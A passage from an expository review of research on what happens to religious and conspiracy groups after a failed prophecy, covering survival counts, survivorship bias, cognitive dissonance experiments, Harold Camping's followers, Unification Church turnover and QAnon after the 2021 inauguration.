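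| Millerites | Several million present-day adherents | About 140 years |
| Martin's group | Martin herself was still a respected leader among people who claim contact with aliens | About 30 years |
| Universal Link | Statements by a few prominent members | About a year |
| True Word sect | Members' testimonies and what the press observed | A few weeks |

For the Southcottians and the Millerites, Melton counts successor bodies, most of whose members had not been born when the prophecy failed. For Martin, he follows the prophet herself, although her original group had broken up. The True Word sect was still together when it left the shelters, but Martin's group was also still together on the morning of 21 December and broke up later.

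In a footnote, Melton adds the Interdenominational Order of Twin Falls, Idaho, which went through the same experience as the Southcottians in the 1930s. In 1985 it was still waiting for the return of a child snatched from the womb of its leader, Frances Sande. Melton does not say how many people were waiting.

The result also depends on whether a reviewer counts sects or local groups. After 1980 the Montana sect carried on in Missoula but almost disappeared in Arkansas, Wyoming and Colorado. That would be one survival in a count of sects, but might be one survival and three collapses in a count of local groups.

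Dawson's list has a similar problem. It includes the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, the Canadian group whose apocalypse Palmer and Finn admired, but according to Kelly, Dawson's source acknowledged that the Institute was already defunct. Kelly treats this as an error, which it is if "survive" means that the group still exists. A defender of Dawson could answer that the Institute outlived its failed prophecy and closed later for other reasons. Medical researchers avoid this ambiguity by reporting how many patients are alive after one year or five, and a review of failed prophecies could do the same for groups.

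### Kelly's recount

Kelly checked what happened to five groups that Melton had used as examples of survival. Two disintegrated immediately, one lost a large share of its members, one came through without serious damage, and the fate of the other cannot be verified.

Kelly names only Martin's group when he summarizes these results, and he counts it among those that disintegrated. Melton's conclusion refers to four examples, so Kelly apparently added Martin's group to them. Southcott's and Miller's followers both left known successors, so they are presumably the survivor and the group with heavy losses. The other group that disintegrated and the unverifiable case would then be the Universal Link and the True Word sect, though not necessarily in that order.

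Adding Martin's group is a little harsh on Melton, who discussed it mainly to argue that it was a poor guide to other groups. But it is not unfair, because he also mentioned her later career as an example of success after a failed prophecy.

By Melton's standard, a group that loses many members has still survived, so two of the five groups lasted, or three if the unverifiable group did. That is a survival rate of 40 to 60 percent. If Martin's group is left out, two or three of the remaining four survived, and the rate rises to 50 to 75 percent. With so few cases, one disputed group can determine whether most groups survive.

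The recount is therefore much better evidence against Melton's generalization than for any particular rate of survival. Melton presented his examples as illustrations of a process he thought was common, and he never claimed they were a fair sample. He added that readers could find many more among the Jehovah's Witnesses, the Worldwide Church of God and the Children of God. He and his readers knew of all three because they were well-known organizations when he wrote.

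Kelly also concluded from the published case studies as a whole that, even leaving survivorship bias aside, the most common outcome for a group after a failed prophecy is its demise. The most common outcome can still occur in fewer than half of cases. If 8 groups out of 20 dissolved, 6 shrank badly and 6 carried on much as before, demise would be the most common outcome although 12 groups still existed. Whether the title *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* is a fair summary or an exaggeration can therefore depend on how a reviewer classifies the groups that shrank.

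### How survivorship bias changes the count

A group that survives is easier to study because it publishes its own history, keeps an address and has members whom a sociologist can interview twenty years later. A dozen people who met in a kitchen and stopped meeting may leave no record.

Suppose that 100 groups predict the end of the world and that 30 of them survive the failure. Scholars eventually find half of the survivors, which makes 15. They find only 5 percent of the 70 groups that dissolved, which makes 3.5 on average. The literature then describes 18.5 groups, of which 15 survived:

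15 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 81 percent

A careful reader of every published case would conclude that about four in five groups survive, but the true figure is three in ten. Reading more cases found the same way would not help, because they would have the same bias.

The result of this calculation depends on how much easier survivors are to find. Here scholars are ten times as likely to find a survivor as a group that dissolved, so true survival odds of 30 to 70 become 300 to 70 in the literature. Anyone who knew this factor could recover the true odds by dividing the odds in the literature by it. The table does this for an imaginary review in which 40 percent of the published cases survived.

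| How much likelier scholars are to find a survivor | True share of groups that survived |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40 percent |
| 3 times | 18 percent |
| 10 times | 6 percent |

Kelly's two arguments reinforce each other. If dying out is the most common outcome even in a literature that overrepresents surviving groups, it should be more common among all the groups that ever set a date.

But nobody has measured the factor, and it probably depends on how researchers find their groups. It must be very large for historians who start from a living church and trace it back to its founding, because they never start from one that has vanished. It should be close to one for researchers who read about a prophecy in a newspaper before the predicted date, because neither they nor the reporter can know whether the group will survive. Newspaper coverage may bias the sample the other way if reporters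 prefer small, eccentric groups, which are more likely to collapse.

The least biased evidence therefore comes from groups that researchers joined before the predicted date. Two such groups are Martin's, which dissolved, and the Montana sect, which survived but lost many members. Two groups are too few to estimate a survival rate, but their outcomes fit Kelly's account better than Melton's claim that testing strengthens a group.

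### Accepted authority and personal revelation

Kelly also uses his contrast between prophecies drawn from an accepted authority and those drawn from personal revelation to predict which groups will last. He counts groups whose leader claims to be divine or psychic among those less likely to last.

The difference makes sense given what each failure discredited. When Miller's date failed, his followers could blame his arithmetic and keep the Book of Daniel, which they had trusted before they heard of him. Martin's followers got their prophecy from her own messages, and she had also written everything else they knew about Sananda. If she was wrong about the flood, they had no independent text to fall back on.

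Most real groups are harder to classify. Southcott claimed direct revelations, but used them to identify herself with a woman in the Book of Revelation. Mrs. Shepard led a Pentecostal church that studied the Bible, but its members went underground because of her own prophecies. Jensen calculated from scripture and also claimed to be a figure promised in it. A researcher who already knows which groups survived could easily sort the doubtful cases to fit the theory, so someone who does not know the outcomes should do the sorting.

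Southcott's movement looks like a counterexample wherever one draws the boundary. Her followers had only her word that she would bear Shiloh, yet by Melton's account most of them stayed after no child was born. The Adventists are a less clear counterexample to Kelly than they first appear. Ellen White's visions helped build the largest Adventist body, but they began after the disappointment, and the date that failed had come from the Bible.

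Other differences between the groups may explain the pattern just as well. A preacher who argues from the Bible can speak in existing churches, so his movement is likely to be larger and have several leaders by the predicted date. A medium in a private house may have only a dozen followers, who all depend on her. If larger groups are more durable, biblical movements would outlast psychic ones even if nobody cared where the prophecy came from. Testing Kelly's idea would require comparing small biblical groups with small psychic groups that have roughly the same number of leaders.

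Survivorship bias probably makes the pattern look weaker than it is. A psychic circle that breaks up may leave less of a record than a failed biblical movement, which has often printed pamphlets and quarreled with the local clergy. The literature would then omit more of the psychic groups that dissolved, and psychic groups would seem more likely to survive than they were.

### Whether the groups would have dissolved anyway

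Small religious groups die for many reasons, so a group's death after a failed prophecy doesn't show that the failure caused it. The short-lived flying-saucer clubs had problems that can arise without a prophecy. In a passage that Kelly quotes, Eghigian lists personality conflicts, differences of opinion about saucers and resentment of the pecking order.

Kelly remarks that neither religious fervor nor cognitive dissonance spared Martin's group "a typically rapid dissolution". This is good evidence against *When Prophecy Fails*, which argues that the failed prophecy left the believers more committed. It is weaker evidence that failed prophecies destroy groups, because if such groups typically dissolve quickly, Martin's might have dissolved even if no prophecy had failed.

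Imagine 100 small groups whose prophecy has failed and 100 similar groups that never set a date. After two years, 70 of the first set and 50 of the second have closed. A reviewer who saw only the first set would correctly report that 70 percent of groups closed after a failed prophecy. But about 50 of those groups would have closed anyway, so the failure accounts for only about 20 of the 70 closures.

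The timing of a group's closure is weak evidence of whether the failed prophecy caused it. If such groups last six months on average and are equally likely to close in any month, one in six will close in the month after the predicted date by coincidence. Martin's group scattered within about three weeks, which suggests that the failure broke it up but doesn't prove it, especially as the police had drawn up a warrant for her arrest. Ten groups that all closed within a month of their dates would be much stronger evidence.

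Even a well-matched comparison could mislead, because groups do not set dates at random. Some leaders may announce a date to revive falling attendance. Their groups would often have closed soon anyway, and readers would wrongly blame the prophecy. Other leaders may announce a date at the height of their success, when members will believe almost anything, and their groups would have had better prospects than most.

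Differences in size make the problem worse. The Jehovah's Witnesses had about two million active members when 1975 passed, along with printing presses and a legal corporation, while Martin had about a dozen core followers in a house in Oak Park. A review that counts each group as one case treats them as equally informative about whether groups survive. An organization as large as the Witnesses would very probably have existed in 1980 whatever it had predicted. Martin's circle might well have broken up by then even if she had never mentioned a flood.

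## Experiments on belief after contrary evidence

Experiments can assign people at random to read or do different things, which provides the comparison group that reviews of surviving groups lack. But experimenters cannot make people expect the end of the world, so psychologists have used milder conflicts between what people believe and what they learn or do, and few of their experiments closely resemble a failed prophecy.

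### A hoax for churchgoing students

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson published the closest laboratory imitation of a failed prophecy in 1975. A 2012 blog post, *Rational processing or rationalization?*, which takes its title from his paper, describes the participants as 50 high-school-age girls in the youth program of a Presbyterian church in central New Jersey. They declared openly whether they believed that Jesus was the Son of God and answered a questionnaire about it. Batson then gave them an invented article with seemingly strong evidence that Jesus's death and resurrection were a hoax, and asked about their beliefs again.

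Batson compared three groups: students who did not already believe in Jesus's divinity, believers who thought the article was false, and believers who thought it was true. The last group reported a stronger belief afterward than before. Batson concluded that facts may not help in an argument with a committed believer, because they have no effect if she rejects them and may make her believe more fervently if she accepts them.

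This is belief intensification. Fieldworkers usually have to guess whether believers recognized the disconfirmation, but Batson asked each student whether she accepted the evidence.

The result rests on very few people, though. There were 50 students in three groups, so at least one group had no more than 16 members. The students also sorted themselves into groups, since Batson gave them all the same article and could not control who accepted it. Those who accepted it may have differed from the other believers in ways that also affected their later answers. Some may have given unusually lukewarm answers the first time, and their scores would then probably have risen on a second questionnaire whatever they read in between. Batson could have measured that rise by giving a random half of the believers a harmless article instead.

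It is also unclear what a student meant by accepting the article. If she had concluded that the resurrection was a fraud, she could hardly have believed in it more than before. She may have meant only that the report looked genuine, or she may have been unsettled and answered the second questionnaire to declare her loyalty. She was among other members of her church and had given up nothing that afternoon. She also answered again in the same session, so the experiment captured only a first reaction.

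A larger replication would settle some of these doubts, but an ethics committee might now object to telling teenagers in a church program that their religion is a fraud. *Responses to Belief-Conflicting Information* (Harmon-Jones, Willardt and colleagues, 2026) describes belief disconfirmation as one of the less explored methods in dissonance research. Defenders of dissonance theory cite thousands of experiments, but only a small share of these gave people evidence against something they believed.

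### Responses that a belief scale misses

Burris, Harmon-Jones and Tarpley (1997) gave religious participants a news story about a tragedy that struck believers while they were praying for safety. The story conflicts with the belief that God is both good and powerful. Participants tended to reconcile the two by appealing to a larger belief, such as the idea that God works in mysterious ways. Jensen's followers gave similar explanations after 1980, when they said that the absence of the predicted war had been a test. People who respond this way protect their belief, but they may not believe any more strongly than before.

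Harmon-Jones and colleagues point out that most dissonance experiments offer participants only one way to reduce their discomfort and then measure how much they use it. A few studies offered two ways, and participants relied more on whichever came first. So if a questionnaire begins by asking how strongly someone believes, the question may cause some of the measured increase in belief. Believers whose prophecy has failed also have other ways to reduce their discomfort, such as blaming an error in the calculation, changing the subject or leaving.

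Harmon-Jones and colleagues asked Americans who supported Donald Trump to explain in their own words how they justified their support given the allegations of sexual misconduct against him. The 113 people who answered in the first study mainly said that they didn't believe the allegations, that other people did similar things, or that they cared about his policies and not his private life. People could give any of these answers without admiring Trump more than before.

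The researchers had randomly assigned some of these participants to read an article about the allegations and others to read one about space exploration. Which article they read made no difference to their written answers. The supporters may have had their justifications ready long before the study, as the Montana sect did by 1986, or the article may have caused too little discomfort to matter. However, an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that strong supporters who read about the allegations and thought the article was accurate were more likely to say they would share a meme mocking Hillary Clinton. As in Batson's study, the people who reacted were those who accepted the unwelcome information.

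Discomfort can also make religious people express more faith even when nobody has challenged their beliefs. Yousaf and Gobet, in *The emotional and attitudinal consequences of religious hypocrisy* (2013), made participants aware that they had not lived up to their religion, and the participants then reported stronger religious attitudes. The effect disappeared if participants first affirmed their values, even in a task unrelated to religion. This suggests that they were restoring a good opinion of themselves rather than defending a doctrine. If the same is true after a failed prophecy, a believer with a good job and a proud family might have less need to defend the date than one with nothing else to be proud of.

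### The backfire effect

Outside the study of religion, the best-known claim of this kind is the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe a falsehood more strongly. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students mock news stories containing a misleading political claim, and some students also read a correction. In one experiment, the claim implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 American invasion. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe this than conservatives who did not.

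The study was widely cited to explain why facts fail to change minds, although its own evidence was mixed. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives in general, but only among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. That exception is consistent with Festinger's theory, since these people presumably cared most, but it comes from a small part of a student sample.

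Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 political issues, many chosen because opinion on them divides along party lines, in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They found no correction that made people believe the false claim more. On average, liberals and conservatives both moved toward the facts, although not always by the same amount.

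Older experiments had also reported that people hold their views more strongly after reading evidence on both sides of a dispute. Lord and colleagues (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment one article suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it increases crime. Participants rated the article on their own side as stronger and reported more extreme views afterward. But Lord and colleagues relied on asking participants how their views had changed, which people may judge poorly. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment, and found that people generally moved toward the evidence they had read, whichever side they started on.

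Participants can therefore criticize unwelcome evidence and still learn from it. Alcock (2018), in *Belief in the Face of Contrary Evidence*, treats Dorothy Martin's group as an example of a "boomerang", in which a belief grows stronger after events have refuted it. He lists this among several ways of protecting a belief, including questioning the source and looking for a loophole. Most of these would explain why someone keeps a belief, but not why she becomes surer of it. The large experiments suggest that people who resist evidence in these ways usually still move toward it, but more slowly.

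However, these experiments do not test the five conditions for intensification. Participants who read a correction about crime rates have rarely sold their houses because of what they believed about crime. Believers in a failed prophecy could therefore react differently from survey participants. But anyone who claims that they do needs evidence from believers, and can no longer rely on a general human tendency to believe falsehoods more strongly after a correction.

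In a later experiment, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) corrected false claims that Trump had made as a candidate. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him about as much as before. Belief in a leader's claims and attachment to the leader often diverge in religious groups too.

### Writing against one's own opinion

Most of the evidence for dissonance theory comes from a different kind of experiment. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959, described in Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues) had people do a boring task, then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those paid $20 did. The explanation was that $20 is a good reason to lie, but someone who lied for $1 has little excuse and can feel better by deciding that the task wasn't so dull.

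Researchers later replaced the money with a choice. In this method, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favor of a policy they dislike. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to start writing. Students who feel they chose to write should have no excuse for contradicting themselves, so they should feel more dissonance and move further toward the essay's position.

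In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a 1983 experiment in which Croyle and Cooper asked 30 students, 10 in each of three groups, to write about banning alcohol on campus. For the replication, researchers in 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis after exclusions. They published their plan before collecting any data.

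In almost every laboratory, the disliked policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students sat at a computer and read that a university committee wanted arguments in favor of the rise, then called the experimenter. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded them that taking part was voluntary, asked if they were willing and had them sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to begin. Students in a third group had the same choice as the high-choice group but suggested other topics for the committee to study. Everyone wrote for up to five minutes and then rated the tuition rise on a scale from 1 to 9. Most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

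| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterward (1–9) | Average rise in support since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High choice, essay for the policy | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Low choice, essay for the policy | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| High choice, neutral essay | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

The reminder made high-choice students feel freer to refuse than low-choice students, but it had no detectable effect on their opinion of the policy. Writing in favor of the policy left both groups slightly less hostile to it than the neutral group.

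The essay can account for only about half a point of the writers' shift of about one point, because the neutral group also moved by about half a point without writing in favor of the policy. The essay writers still strongly opposed the policy.

It is also unclear whether dissonance caused the half-point difference. Students who wrote for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, as the theory predicts. But within the high-choice group, the students who felt most uncomfortable favored the policy least afterward. Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort explained the difference between the groups, although they had not designed the study to test this. Another possible explanation is self-persuasion, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find one or two convincing.

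### Ten people per group

Croyle and Cooper had found a very large effect, with d = 2.40. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 2.40 means the average person in one group scores higher than about 99 percent of the other group. Vaidis and colleagues cite 0.43 as typical in social psychology, which puts the average person above about 67 percent of the other group. In the replication, the effect of choice on attitude change was 0.02, and the effect of writing an essay supporting the policy instead of a neutral one was 0.31.

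Small groups help explain such large published effects. When two groups of 10 differ by chance and the researcher applies the usual 5 percent threshold, the observed d must be at least

2.10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.94

to count as statistically significant. The 2.10 is the standard cutoff for two groups of this size. If the true effect is 0.43, an experiment with 10 people per group will reach significance only about one time in seven, and whenever it does, it will report an effect more than twice as large as the real one. If journals mostly print the significant results, readers will see a series of large effects.

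*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a reply to critics, examined 104 earlier experiments that used this method. They averaged fewer than 17 people per group, with a maximum of 70. Detecting an effect size of 0.43 four times out of five requires about 86 people per group. None of the experiments followed a plan registered in advance. Their findings could still be right, but the large number of experiments is weaker evidence than it seems.

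In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that Croyle and Cooper's 1983 study was also a strange choice for replication because it found the attitude change in only one of its two experiments. Vaidis and colleagues had selected it because it measured opinions before and after the essay and had two comparison groups, which many similar studies lack. Finding the effect in only one of two tiny experiments is also a reason to doubt the original result.

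The Harmon-Joneses also warned that researchers who expect to find nothing can unintentionally get that result. This warning is hard to apply to the replication because several of the laboratories had previously found dissonance effects, and results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

### Whether the low-choice students felt free

The most serious criticism, made by the Harmon-Joneses, is that students in the low-choice group felt free enough to experience dissonance too, which would explain why they changed their opinions as much as the high-choice group. The low-choice students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, not far below the middle of the scale. Consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary, which may have made it harder to create a group that feels it has no choice.

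In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalyzed the data by how free each student felt, regardless of her group. Among students who wrote in favor of the policy, only those who reported a lot of freedom came to support it more.

Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom in their low-choice groups, yet researchers had still counted those studies as support for the theory. They also warned that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel pushed into writing the essay and also be unlikely to change her mind. In the neutral group, the students who felt freer moved less toward the policy, which dissonance theory does not explain.

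The two criticisms are also hard to reconcile. The Harmon-Joneses' argument works best if everyone who feels more than a certain level of freedom feels full dissonance, but the reanalysis treats freedom as a matter of degree. If it is a matter of degree, high-choice students should have changed their minds at least somewhat more than low-choice students, because they rated their freedom two points higher. Yet the upper limit of the confidence interval for the effect of choice on attitude change is only 0.11, about a fifth of the 0.51 that one review of earlier experiments found.

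The Harmon-Joneses also cited a 2025 experiment in which the attitudes GPT-4o expressed shifted to match an essay it had written, and shifted more when the instructions offered a choice. They suggested that this may be the best proof that the effect occurs in humans, since the model learned its behavior from people. But it learned from people's writing, which includes decades of textbooks describing how participants in dissonance experiments behave.

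Sleegers and colleagues tested one method, agreed that other methods might provide good evidence, and did not claim to have refuted dissonance theory. They complained that if a short filler task, a face mask or a slightly long essay can each explain away a missing effect, the theory should have specified this in advance.

These essay experiments have little bearing on failed prophecy. The students received no evidence against their beliefs and saw no prediction of theirs fail. A student who reduces dissonance in such an experiment also becomes less attached to her original opinion, whereas the believers in question become more attached to theirs. Even a perfect replication would not have shown that anyone believes a prophecy more after it fails.

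The only link is commitment, because writers have often cited the essay experiments as evidence that freely chosen acts commit people to a belief. The replication weakens that evidence. The experiments also cannot show whether giving up a job commits a person more strongly than writing for five minutes does.

### Five dollars now or five hundred later

Harold Camping, a California evangelist, predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. According to Alcock, Camping said that earthquakes would strike each region at 6 p.m. local time and 200 million Christians would rise to heaven. A fireball would then destroy the world on 21 October. Camping's broadcasting network, Family Radio, spent millions of dollars on publicity, including 5,000 billboards in the United States. Many followers quit their jobs, sold their possessions and planned their spending so that they would need no money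 after May.

The economists Augenblick, Cunha, Dal Bó and Rao tried to measure how sincerely people believed a prophecy before it failed (*The Economics of Faith*, 2016). They offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 right away and a larger sum, up to $500, paid only after 21 May. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but do not set dates.

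Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for far smaller sums. For someone who cares only about how much she can expect to spend, $5 now is worth as much as $500 later when

5 = p × 500, so p = 0.01

where p is the chance that she will be able to use the later payment. A follower who preferred the $5 was acting as if that chance was below 1 percent.

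The Adventists' choices make it less likely that Camping's followers took the $5 because they were impatient or doubted that the economists would pay. If either were the reason, the Adventists should have taken the $5 too, unless they differed in patience or trust. But the offer could not entirely separate belief from loyalty. A follower who had told everyone that the world was ending would have admitted a doubt by accepting money for June, and some people might give up $500 to avoid that. The study also had only a few dozen participants, and the followers who agreed to take part may not have been typical.

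Even so, this is some of the best evidence that members of a millenarian group meant what they said, and it is much harder to dismiss than an interview, where people can claim certainty without giving anything up. It also shows that Camping's followers met the theory's requirement of deep conviction more clearly than most of the people around Dorothy Martin. The choices measured belief only before the date, so they cannot show whether the followers believed more or less afterward. Repeating the offer in early October, with payment after the 21st, would have directly tested whether their belief had intensified.

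Two days after the date passed, Camping announced that 21 May had been "an invisible Judgment Day" and that the world would still end on 21 October. This spiritualization came almost as quickly as Martin's message. But Camping had told listeners to leave their churches, so many heard his explanation over the radio and not among fellow believers. When October passed as well, he gave up, and in March 2012 he apologized and said that setting a date had been sinful.

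Alcock suggests that Camping's apology deprived his followers of a chance to believe that their faith had saved the world. But for nearly ten months before the apology, they had Camping's other explanation, and for five of those months they also had a new date.

Nobody knows how many followers accepted either one, because no membership roll listed the radio listeners. The journalist Tom Bartlett interviewed some believers before and after the date, and described the conversations in *Religion Dispatches* in 2012. One of them, a young engineer, insisted that he had never claimed to be certain about 21 May. When Bartlett read him the transcript of their earlier interview, he seemed genuinely surprised by what he had said.

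## Interviews and online records of those who left and those who stayed

The engineer who misremembered his own certainty was still willing to talk to a journalist. To learn how a failed prophecy affects individuals, researchers must also find people who no longer talk about it, and estimate how many of them would have left even if the prophecy had not failed.

The best figures on ordinary leaving come from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954 and whose members outsiders called Moonies. In the 1970s many parents in the West thought it had brainwashed their children. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that 90 percent did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord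 within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10 percent joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

So about six in ten of the people who joined had gone within two years. If they left at a steady rate, the share who would leave in any six months is

1 − 0.4^(1/4) ≈ 20 percent

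If 100 such recruits predict the end of the world and nothing happens, about 20 of them will have left six months later even if the failure bothered nobody. Long-standing members leave more slowly. The Jehovah's Witnesses lost only about 12 percent of their active members over 1977 and 1978. A fair baseline for departures after a failed prophecy therefore has to come from people who have belonged for about as long as the believers.

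Barker's figures are also an imperfect baseline. Unificationists hoped to restore God's kingdom on earth, and some may have left because it was slow to arrive. But Barker does not connect the departures with any particular date.

Movements rarely publish their turnover, because it shows that many members were disappointed. Barker, in *New Religious Movements*, points out that their opponents play it down too, since people leaving freely is evidence against irresistible mind control. The Church of Scientology counts everyone who has ever taken one of its courses as a Scientologist. Barker once said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies (members of the Unification Church), and an anti-cult campaigner protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right if many of those recruits had since left. In *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986), she estimates that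 30,000 or more people may have passed through the Unification Church in the West during the 1970s, although it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there at once.

### Why people say they left

For *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God with 45 who still belonged. Each person completed a questionnaire and an interview of one to two hours. According to Dole's (1991) review in *Cultic Studies Journal*, Wright identified five factors in leaving: contact with the outside world, an exclusive relationship between two people, the promised transformation of the world, emotional bonds with the group, and the conduct of its leaders.

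The promised transformation comes closest to a failed prophecy. One person Wright interviewed remembered being "so convinced that the tribulation was going to start" as the Book of Revelation describes. However, a group can disappoint its members in this way without a predicted date passing, if the new world always seems a few years away.

Wright chose equal numbers of leavers and members, so his study cannot show how common leaving was. He found the leavers through advertisements on college campuses and through each other, while the three movements gave him access to the members. Dole, who believed that cults do brainwash people, criticized both methods and complained that Wright did not report how long ago people had left. That matters because, as Barker notes, people's accounts of joining and leaving grow more selective over time. Accounts also differ by how people left, with those whom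 "deprogrammers" had kidnapped and held until they renounced the movement condemning it more harshly than those who had walked out.

Even an honest former member may not mention a failed prophecy that influenced her. Giving it as her reason means admitting she believed it, and it is less embarrassing to blame a quarrel or a domineering leader. The failure may also have influenced her indirectly. For example, she might stop trusting the leader when the predicted date passes in spring, then leave in the autumn after an argument about money that she would once have let go. She would truthfully say that she left over money. Something similar could have happened to the Montana sect's later defectors.

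Knutby Filadelfia, a Pentecostal community in Sweden, survived a scandal in which one leader's wife was killed and a court convicted the pastor and one of his mistresses. About twelve years later, many members left and the community closed. *The Demise of Religion* (Stausberg, Wright and Cusack, 2020) summarizes the combination of causes that Liselotte Frisk identified: disillusionment with the leaders, the main leader's isolation, failed prophecy, exhaustion, and the arrival of therapists with links to anti-cult networks. An interviewer who recorded only one reason per person could easily have missed the prophecy.

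Counting departures can reveal an effect that no former member mentions. A hypothetical group normally loses two members a month, always over quarrels. In the three months after a failed date, it loses eight a month, and all 24 leavers say they quarreled with someone. That is 18 more departures than normal, and the failed prophecy may have caused them, although none of the leavers blamed it. Conversely, a former member may wrongly blame the prophecy because outsiders find that explanation easy to understand.

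### QAnon after the inauguration

Social media should make such counts easier, because posts are dated. Researchers have used these posts to study QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that began on the message board 4chan in October 2017. An anonymous writer called Q claimed to be a senior government insider. In *QAnon shifts into the mainstream, remains a far-right ally* (2022), Zihiri, Lima and colleagues counted 4,953 messages that Q had posted by 8 December 2020. Followers believed that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of child-abusing elites and would have its members arrested in an event called the Storm.

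Many QAnon followers expected Trump to begin a second term on 20 January 2021, declare martial law and start the arrests. Joe Biden took office instead. As McDonald (2021) describes in *How QAnon Reacts to Failed Predictions*, many then moved the date to 4 March, and some later to 20 March.

Q's first prediction, in 2017, was that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested, and Bellingcat's *The QAnon Timeline* (2021) counts four years of failed prophecies before the inauguration. So anyone still active in January 2021 had either ignored several failures or joined recently.

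The effect of the inauguration is also hard to separate from that of the platforms' bans. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts on 8 January, after the riot at the Capitol, according to *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. That was twelve days before the prophecy failed, so a drop in posts between December and February could be due to the ban, the failure or both.

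An earlier ban suggests how many users a platform can silence by itself. After Reddit banned QAnon forums in 2018, about a third of the users studied in *Characterizing Reddit Participation of Users Who Engage in the QAnon Conspiracy Theories* (2022) stopped using the site, and many of the others posted less. On Twitter, 25,318 accounts in a large pro-QAnon cluster, more than half of the total, were suspended or closed by August 2021, compared with 653 in the anti-QAnon cluster. *A network-based approach to QAnon user dynamics and topic diversity* (2021) counts suspended and closed accounts together, so these figures cannot show how many people left by choice.

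Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, tracked tens of millions of uses of QAnon catchphrases up to April 2021. Axios' *Why QAnon is disappearing from online view* (2021) reports that the phrases had almost vanished from mainstream platforms after Google, Facebook and Twitter acted against them. But this doesn't show that followers left, because they may just have changed their vocabulary. After Twitter restricted QAnon in the summer of 2020, tweets with QAnon keywords fell sharply, yet *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021) found that the same accounts kept tweeting about as much as before. New accounts produced less than 3 percent of the tweets.

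### Who moved and who posted more

Some people moved to other platforms. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) found that 17.6 percent of the QAnon users it studied on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, had registered in September 2018, the month Reddit banned their forums. More people posted in QAnon groups on the messaging app Telegram after Facebook's removals in October 2020, and activity peaked early in 2021, according to *On the Globalization of the QAnon Conspiracy Theory Through Telegram* (2021). Research cited in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that users of the social network Parler did not spend less time on fringe platforms overall after Amazon stopped hosting it in January 2021.

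People who posted more because the prophecy had failed are harder to find. Zihiri and colleagues examined 28 QAnon groups and channels on Telegram and found a surge in messages around 6 January, two weeks before the prophecy failed. They counted messages per group, so newcomers from Twitter could have produced the surge without any existing member posting more.

McDonald reported in March 2021 that the main QAnon channels and influencers still had as much engagement as before January. He found followers moving the predicted Storm to a later date, claiming that Q's real aim had been to wake people up, or trusting in a divine plan they could not understand. Some announced they were leaving. But steady engagement does not mean the same people stayed. If 500 of a channel's 1,000 regular commenters gave up after the inauguration and 500 newcomers from Twitter replaced them, engagement would stay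 the same.

Four months later, *QAnon is not Dead* (Wildon, 2021) reported a 78 percent fall in active membership across 30 Telegram groups. Of the 639,909 accounts that had ever posted in these groups, 135,150 were still members. This is a large loss, but the figure compares everyone who had ever posted with those who remained, like comparing the 30,000 people who passed through the Unification Church with its membership on one day. By this measure, a group with a constant 100 members would show a 78 percent "fall" once about 350 people had joined and left.

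Many of the accounts Wildon counted may never have belonged to committed followers. Some groups made newcomers post once to prove they were human. Telegram also deletes accounts by default after six months of inactivity, so accounts that people opened in January 2021 and soon abandoned would have begun to disappear in July, the month Wildon published his results.

Surveys can reach people who never post. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* reports that 5 percent of Americans called themselves QAnon believers in August 2019 and 6 percent in May 2021, which is not a significant difference. The movement could still have grown during 2020 and shrunk after the inauguration, since neither survey took place between those dates. A question about whether elites run a huge child sex trafficking racket is more useful because it was asked in October 2020, only three months before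 the inauguration. At that time 35 percent agreed, compared with 34 percent in May 2021. The failure of the Storm apparently had little effect on how many people held this broader belief, which is much more common than belief in QAnon. Neither question asked about the failed prediction, and Zihiri and colleagues caution that some people answer questions about QAnon insincerely.

### What a silent account shows

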